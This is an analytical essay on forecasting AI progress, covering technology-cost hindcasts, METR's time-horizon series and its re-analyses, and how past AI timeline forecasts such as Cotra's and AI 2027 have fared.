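Most of the 53 technologies improved much more slowly than AI has recently. The costs of only five fell by 30% or more a year: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. No other cost fell by more than about 11% a year. The five account for 14% of all the forecasts, and nearly all of those are for transistors and memory, two semiconductor products that share many causes of progress. The tests are therefore good evidence about ordinary industrial progress but much weaker evidence about very fast progress.

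Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. Across the 53, the yearly noise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. A cost that falls by 39% a year, or 0.5 in logarithms, would typically have noise of 0.40.

Suppose such a technology will become useful for some purpose once it is 148 times cheaper. On the current trend, that will take ten years. The next table shows the dates when the target is one standard error above or below the forecast, assuming that the forecaster knows the size of the noise and that θ is 0.63. The technology has roughly a two-in-three chance of reaching the target between these dates.

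| Yearly changes used | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 years | 21 years |
| 15 | 7 years | 16 years |
| 60 | 7 years | 15 years |

A longer record mostly makes the late date earlier. Having only five yearly changes is a good reason to allow for a long delay, but not to rule out an early arrival. Increasing the number of yearly changes from fifteen to sixty alters the range by about a year.

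### Forecasting from production instead of time

The forecasts so far extrapolate progress over time. AI forecasters often extrapolate it against computing power instead, because they expect the causes of progress to predict it better than time does. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested a similar idea on 51 technologies. An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

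They again made forecasts from six years of data. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, their expected squared error, in units of the yearly noise and ignoring autocorrelation, is

τ + (total future growth in x)²/(sum of squared past yearly growth in x)

The first term again comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated slope. If production always grows at the same rate, the second term becomes τ²/m and the formula is the same as the one for forecasts based on time.

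Experience curves did only slightly better than time trends, even though Lafond and colleagues gave them the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. The two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Cumulative production had grown so smoothly that plotting costs against it was almost the same as plotting them against the date. If production had sped up and slowed down, the slope of the experience curve could have been estimated more precisely.

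The same problem arises with AI. If computing power has grown at a steady rate, a graph of capability against computing power contains little more information about the slope than a graph of capability against time. The graph against computing power does help if growth in computing power is about to change, but only if computing power caused the progress.

In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative production of solar panels grew about 37% a year and prices fell about 11% a year. If growth in cumulative production slowed to 17% a year, the experience curve would predict a price decline of only 6% a year, while the time trend would still predict 11%. Data from years of steady growth cannot show which prediction is right. Lafond and colleagues stress that the link between production and cost may not be causal, since lower prices also increase demand. *Technological improvement rate estimates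 for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that performance can keep improving exponentially even when the number of patents, a rough measure of effort, does not grow exponentially.

Lafond and colleagues had less success explaining the size of their errors. They used a correlation parameter of 0.19, the average from the individual records. Values fitted to the forecast errors were often nearer 0.4 and changed with the amount of data and how far ahead the forecasts looked. They take this as a sign that the model is wrong in some way or that the process changes over time. They also warn that their records come from published experience curves, so technologies with tidy trends are probably overrepresented.

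Later work confirms that the choice of model matters. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers (which split water to make hydrogen), finds that reasonable models with the same learning rate can give very different cost projections because they differ in how far progress in one country or design spreads to others. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) uses hindcasts to compare four models of the cost of solar power excluding the panels. It chooses a model of the global average, noting that such a model may work better when the separate series are correlated. AI companies also learn from each other, so treating each company's progress as a separate record would have a similar drawback.

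### How often fast progress ends

Farmer and Lafond chose technologies that had improved over the whole record, so their hindcasts do not give a base rate for how often fast trends end. A technology whose cost fell quickly for six years and then rose again could have been excluded. The 13 they excluded include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year, as well as petrol, crude oil and maize. Someone making forecasts at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

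The paper also mentions trends that did end. The cost of building coal power plants fell until about 1980 and then began to rise. A 1980 forecast of nuclear power that extended past production would have been far more optimistic than one made from recent data.

Studies of performance, rather than cost, often find steady long-run progress. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports rates of improvement from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies, each roughly constant over time. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, the performance of an individual component can level off at one firm while the best performance across the whole field keeps rising. By analogy, one AI method could stall without ending progress in AI. But these studies also concentrate on fields that kept improving, so they probably overstate how long a typical trend lasts.

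Progress looks much less steady in data on individual product features. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million records of electronic components to track 29 features, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each feature, they followed the best products on sale and counted a year as a substantial advance if the best value to date improved by more than about 26%. Most runs of consecutive advances (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the logarithmic improvement. Across a larger set of 204 features, adding information about competition and the range of products did not improve forecasts of the next advance.

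A single fast year is therefore weak evidence about the next one, at least for component features. These features are narrow, though, and a large jump makes the new record harder to beat. A missing year of data also ends a run. An AI time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, so several years of steady growth at that rate would form a single run longer than most in this sample. The further speed-up since 2024 is closer to the short bursts that M'Hamdi and Jeong describe, and anyone who extends it for ten years needs another reason to think it will last.

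Extrapolating from early data can also produce errors in long manufacturing runs. Johnstone (2022), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, quotes an estimate that forecasts of labour hours for later batches, based on early ones, are off by about 25% even in ideal conditions. He says the main reason is that learning curves are often not straight over a product's whole life.

But forecasts of slowdowns have a poor record too. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, note that most energy models have underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves, in which growth accelerates, slows and levels off. An S-curve fitted to AI progress therefore may not reliably predict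 when that progress will slow.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work from 2021 in which experience curves predicted the cost of energy technologies better than experts did. It also describes a way to use experts when a technology has too little data for a curve. The forecaster asks them how complex the design is and how much it must vary between customers, then looks up how fast similar technologies improved. In tests on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This outside view relies on the records of similar technologies, not on the technology's own age. For AI, the hard part would be finding technologies that are similar enough.

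### From costs to AGI

The finding that more data gives better forecasts applies to data on the same technology. AI's seventy-year record covers several methods and very different amounts of computing power. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) found that breaks in the number of AI patents cluster around 2010–2011 in most areas of technology. This gives some support to treating the years since then as one regime, although patents measure research activity rather than capability. If those years are one regime, the hindcasts support using all fifteen of them rather than only the last five, but give much less support for adding the previous 55.

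Capability is also harder to measure than cost. Solar power prices in dollars per watt are roughly comparable between 1980 and 2010. Farmer and Lafond admit that even some of their products, such as televisions, changed too much in quality for their prices to be compared fairly. AI capability has no natural unit, and a trend can look steady on one test and uneven on another.

Turning a trend into a date also requires a target. Farmer and Lafond considered a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and never gets cheaper. Their model gives solar an even chance of undercutting it after about eleven years. They can calculate this because they know the rival's price, but nobody knows what level of measured capability would amount to AGI. If the fast technology in the earlier example had to become 22,000 times cheaper instead of 148 times, the expected date would move from ten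 years away to twenty. Replacing five years of data with sixty moves each end of the range by less than that.

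## What the AI capability measurements of 2019 to 2026 can distinguish

METR's time horizon, which expresses capability in hours of human work, is the closest thing AI has to a price in dollars per watt. The series runs from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the models of autumn 2026. People outside METR have re-analysed it several times, and some conclusions depend much less on the choice of method than others.

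### How METR measures a time horizon

No single test is both easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to measure current models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person about a second to research problems that take many hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes it possible to plot a long-term trend. AI systems reach full marks on most tests within a few years, and the replacement test has a different scale, so the scores can't be combined into one trend.

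METR hires skilled engineers and researchers to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when log₂(t) = α/β, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1 give a horizon of 64 minutes for 50% success and about 25 minutes for 80% success. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

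The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of unattended work.

### One series, three growth rates

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of the more recent models. METR (2026) gives doubling times of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023 and 88.6 days for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. The last column extends each trend to 125 years of work, a length used in a later analysis.

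| Models included | Doubling time | Time from Opus 4.5 to a month-long horizon | Month-long horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.7 years | July 2028 | 2034 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 | 2031 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 | 2029 |

Changing the starting year moves the first date by about a year and a half and the second by more than four years. All three samples include the models released since 2024, so the three measurements are not independent.

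Estimates for the same period also change as new data arrive. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, using more models and a different set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time for 2024 and 2025 together that was shorter than any of these.

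METR also corrected the horizons in March 2026, fixing a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent values by as much as a quarter. If Opus 4.5's horizon was inflated by that much, and the growth rates stay the same, the projected dates for month-long tasks move one to two months later. A larger problem is that the best models began to solve most of the tasks. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, which is eleven months of progress at the fastest of the three rates and two years at the slowest. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

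In November 2026 METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also wrote in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

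This allows a rough test of the three rates. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the rate since 2019 predicts a horizon of 14 hours by then, the rate since 2023 predicts 24 hours and the rate since 2024 predicts 49 hours. Astra's horizon, a working week, is about 40 hours. The two models' horizons come from different sets of tasks, and either could easily be off by a factor of two, but the rate since 2024 came closest, although it rests on the shortest record. Anyone who dismissed that two-year trend as too short to use would have made a poor forecast for 2026. However, this test covers only nine months, and an error in the estimated rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

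Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon reaches a working month in March, June or October 2027 at the same three rates. Results from new models have therefore narrowed the range of dates from 17 months to seven.

### Four curves through the same results

All three rates assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant speed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried other possibilities using an item-response model, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Moss let ability follow one of four paths over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; an accelerating quadratic curve; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a curve that levels off.

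All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss considers too little to choose between them.

| Path of ability | Month-long horizon, average date | 125-year horizon, average date | 125-year horizon, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
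| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Moss chose 125 years as a possible threshold for the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model. Moss says the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exactly known.

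Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

On the straight line in Moss's analysis, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the same as METR's 130.8 days. Yet the line reaches a month-long horizon a year later than the calculation from METR's table. Since the slopes agree, the difference must come from where the lines start or how many hours count as a month.

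A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that over the whole period only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit well. Moss then repeated the analysis with all the data, and the scores differed by even less, about 3 points. The older models also introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. Adding older data, as the sample-size objection recommends, therefore didn't help to choose between the curves, and it raised the question of whether the process had changed at the kink.

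In the other exchange, which was about reliability, Moss claimed that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. For the newest model discussed, Moss's method gave a horizon of about 5 minutes and METR's gave 42. METR's researcher answered that a curve fitted to all tasks already reflects much of this variation, and Moss withdrew the description of METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model counted errors in the estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty.

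The level of the 80% horizon is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten. In Moss's tables, changing the definition of 80% success moves the forecast dates by only ten to twenty months. The choice of curve moves the date for the 125-year horizon by more than that.

METR prefers an exponential curve to an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including the one in Moss's fourth curve, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling. Moss's curve will soon be testable, because it levels off before month-long tasks, which are only two doublings beyond a working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2027.

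### Whether every doubling is equal

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of length with a curve that could take any shape as long as it never fell.

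Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult. Outside that range, difficulty rose with task length at a fairly steady rate. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. The flexible curve also predicted success on unseen families of tasks better than METR's formula did, by all twelve measures used. Most of the gain in accuracy came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era.

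Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method, like METR's, does not use release dates when estimating horizons, so the formula does not create the pattern over time. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The recent speed-up therefore appears whether or not ability is measured in hours of human work.

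The unit matters more for forecasts. The longest tasks in their data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relationship between length and difficulty in longer tasks. If difficulty hardly changes between a week and a month, a small improvement in ability could extend a system's horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon would seem to stall while ability kept improving at the old rate. So a bend in METR's line would not by itself show that the regime had changed.

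### How independent the measurements are

METR runs each system about a thousand times, but most of these runs are repeated attempts at the same tasks, and their results tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. The tasks are also related. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others.

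All the systems also take the same test, so if METR had overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long but the doubling time would be unchanged. A METR researcher says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Errors in the human times for long tasks are more serious, because only the newest models can do those tasks. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Suppose the estimates were twice the true times, so that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 6 hours instead of 12. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, so the doubling time between the two models would be 4.4 months instead of 3.4, or about 30% longer. If the trend is measured from GPT-4, which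 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, the same error lengthens the doubling time by only 15%, from 4.7 to 5.4 months. The sample-size objection has a concrete basis here, because the same error distorts the shorter record about twice as much as the longer one.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and growth would look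 slower than it was.

Every record-holding model that Lee lists, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and each company builds on its earlier models. These models therefore provide very few independent observations of how fast AI usually progresses, but they can still give a good estimate of how fast these two companies have improved their models.

### Other indices and saturated tests

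A second collection of tasks can show whether METR's tasks happened to be unusual. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an item-response model to combine many benchmarks into one score, without converting it into hours. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's doubling times imply that growth since 2024 has been a little over twice as fast as over the full period. METR's choice of tasks therefore probably did not create the speed-up. But both measures cover the same companies and the same investment boom, so their agreement is not evidence that the boom will last. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it is not a second measurement.

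The evidence for a further acceleration since late 2025 is more mixed. Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the end of 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, estimates a much larger change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

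That result depends partly on internal models the public has never seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make this argument harder to maintain, but they cover only one company for one year. If the analysts chose October 2025 as the turning point after seeing the scores, the interval is also too narrow.

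METR's explanation for the speed-up could matter more than the size of the speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. Such a feedback loop would be a reason to expect fast progress to continue, based on the cause of the trend rather than on another data point. However, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

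Scores on individual tests have shown even larger gains. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the best AI score rose from 0.5% in spring 2026 to 62.7% in September.

Steady progress can also produce jumps like these. Suppose all the tasks in a test take people between 4 and 16 hours. If AI systems' horizon doubles every four months, it would cross that range in eight months, and scores would go from low to high without any acceleration. Benchmark developers make this more likely by the tasks they choose. A METR researcher says developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one to two years. Once models score nearly 100%, the test can't measure further progress.

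GPT-6 Astra achieved both September scores and is also in METR's latest results. The three tests therefore add evidence that its abilities extend beyond software tasks, but they provide only one observation of how quickly OpenAI produced it. The software around a model can also greatly affect its score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, measured Astra's 62.7% with its standard setup. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's context-management features. Someone who compared the 62.7% with an earlier model's score from the second setup could mistake a difference in software for a decline in ability.

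### Real work and the route to AGI

The measurements leave little doubt that AI systems have recently improved quickly at tasks a computer can check. OpenAI's records of its own research allow a rare comparison with ordinary work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of that length without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

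METR's formula can convert these percentages into approximate horizons if we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of five months. That is similar to the trend on METR's tasks, but the October horizon is only about a twentieth of a working week. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success falls more gradually with task length in October than in March. Both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are only a rough guide. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

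Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on real research grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and that the gap is widening. The calculation above suggests that this can be true even while the 50% horizon grows quickly. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to work without supervision should then give more weight to the 80% series, but it covers only a few months at one company, a much shorter record than the trend it is supposed to correct.

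Progress also varies between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If computer-use horizons doubled every four months, they would take about two years to reach the level measured for software. For some work, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it, as in a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks that Nguyen and Fithian cite.

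Work that requires judgement is harder still to place on the graph. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is often vague or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. To measure how fast models are improving at such work, METR would have to repeat the tests on later models, since these results cover only current ones.

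Even within software, predicting a date for AGI requires an assumption about time horizons longer than any system has reached. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite time horizon, so many forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last as AI approaches that point. AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how quickly the doublings get easier. A METR researcher notes that there is little data on this rate, and that changing the setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

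## How forecasts based on short and long records have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2050. But a few predicted dates have already passed, and forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions, such as about algorithmic efficiency or the following year's test results.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected AGI in 2010 because he thought computers would match the human brain's computing power by then, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Davidson estimates that a billion dollars could buy a machine with that much computing power by 2010. Moravec's long trend in hardware was sound enough, but he wrongly assumed that AGI would arrive with the hardware. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who also reasoned from computing power in about 2000, predicted AGI in the late 2020s and could still be right.

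### Cotra's six image models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when a developer could afford it. She gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

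The date in Cotra's forecast depended on growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with the outcome, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Her forecast requires effective compute to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at a constant 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7.

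Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. They retrained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 model, and found that the newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The table includes this result and her other evidence. Yearly gains were calculated from halving times, or halving times from yearly gains.

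| Source | Computation needed halves every | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 32 months | 1.3 times |
| Six image models, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Optimisation software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Six fields in a 2013 study | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Epoch AI's later estimate for AI | 7.6 months | 3.0 times |

Six models are a small sample, but chance variation in the sample can't explain much of the error. At 3.0 times a year, efficiency would have risen about 2,200-fold in seven years instead of 44-fold. A longer record would hardly have helped, since the 21-year series on optimisation software also pointed to a rate far below 3.0.

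The choice of task mattered much more than the length of the record. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra's evidence covered enough years, but it included too few kinds of problem, none of them as hard as training a leading AI model.

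She then lowered the rate from 1.7 to 1.3 because she thought researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Measured in logarithms, this adjustment accounts for 31% of her error on algorithmic progress, and the gap between the image models and Epoch AI's estimate accounts for the other 69%. Raising the rate by the same factor would have given 2.2, which is still too low. Astral Codex Ten later defended her choice of source, claiming that no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, although her report discusses the 2013 study.

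On these numbers, algorithms explain about three-quarters of the error in effective compute. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out of her model, probably explain most of the rest. This split is less certain because the essay gives the same figure, 3.6, for the growth she expected in effective compute and for the measured growth in physical computing power alone. The match may be a coincidence or a mistake.

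Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single values instead of distributions. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on both early and late dates.

Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived, so this judgment compares her forecast with newer ones. So far only her growth rate has failed a test. Crox's version of Davidson's 2023 model, which uses the higher growth rates among other changes, gives about 2030, compared with 2043 for the original.

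### An S-curve through fifteen models

Forecasters who rely on a short record can also predict progress that is too slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The paper was published in February 2026, eight months after the slowdown would have begun on this curve.

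An S-curve of this type is at half its final height at the inflection point, which leaves room for only one more doubling. Extrapolating backward from Claude Opus 4.5 at METR's growth rates gives the best models of June 2025 horizons of roughly one and a half to three hours, so the ceiling would be three to six hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already near the top of that range. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was well above the range but very uncertain. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, far above any of these ceilings.

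*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among premature predictions of a plateau, followed by repeated forecasts that solar installations and falling birth rates were about to level off. Because the list includes only failures, it doesn't show how often such predictions succeed. The essay also describes one plateau that did occur, in the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the ramjet.

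Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. They warn that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm.

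Measuring errors in minutes also meant that little more than a year of data determined where the curve would bend, even though the data start in 2019. When those errors are squared, a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as a 20% miss on a four-minute one. Eight of the 15 models came out in the last 14 months of the data, and these had the longest horizons.

A second model in the paper multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning skills that developers began to train in 2024. The first curve bends in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Astra, which came out two months later, was well above METR's long-run trend. This is evidence against the second model too, although it comes from a single system tested on a new set of tasks.

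The reasoning behind that model has held up better than the dates it predicted. Each technique eventually stops yielding large gains, so exponential growth lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new ones. Ge and colleagues leave it to specialists to judge whether another technique is coming.

### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* gave great weight to recent trends and expected growth to accelerate further. A year later, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

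The estimate of 65% of the predicted pace depends on the averaging method. The category averages in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* range from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, with a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the forecasters did not want that topic to dominate. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. When the forecasters also allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range becomes mid-2028 to mid-2030.

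By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses 75% as a working figure, which implies that an AI able to replace a company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasters had removed their mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions from the calculation, so the rise from 65% to 75% does not show that progress sped up.

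They also gave themselves a much lower grade on how far AI speeds up programming, partly because they now think they overestimated the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site added that the data are extremely sparse, with perhaps one study that timed programmers at work and otherwise mostly people's impressions. The small-sample objection is fully justified for this quantity.

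The forecasters' own dates got later during 2025. Then, in the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo made his median for automated coding earlier, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a new version of METR's data and results from three more models among the reasons. Someone who weights recent evidence heavily has to accept revisions this large every few months.

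### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. A month later, Opus 4.6's time horizon was already halfway to her median. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

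Extending METR's three growth rates from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives time horizons of 22, 45 and 124 hours. Her first forecast was therefore almost the same as the long-run trend, with a small allowance for the faster recent one. If Astra's time horizon of a working week keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 85 hours by the end of the year, which would make her first forecast far too low and her second somewhat too high.

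### What 421 people expected of 2025

These forecasts come from a few specialists. The largest group whose short-run predictions have been scored is the 421 people who took a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their predictions with the results, and Cotra came third. Half the participants expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X.

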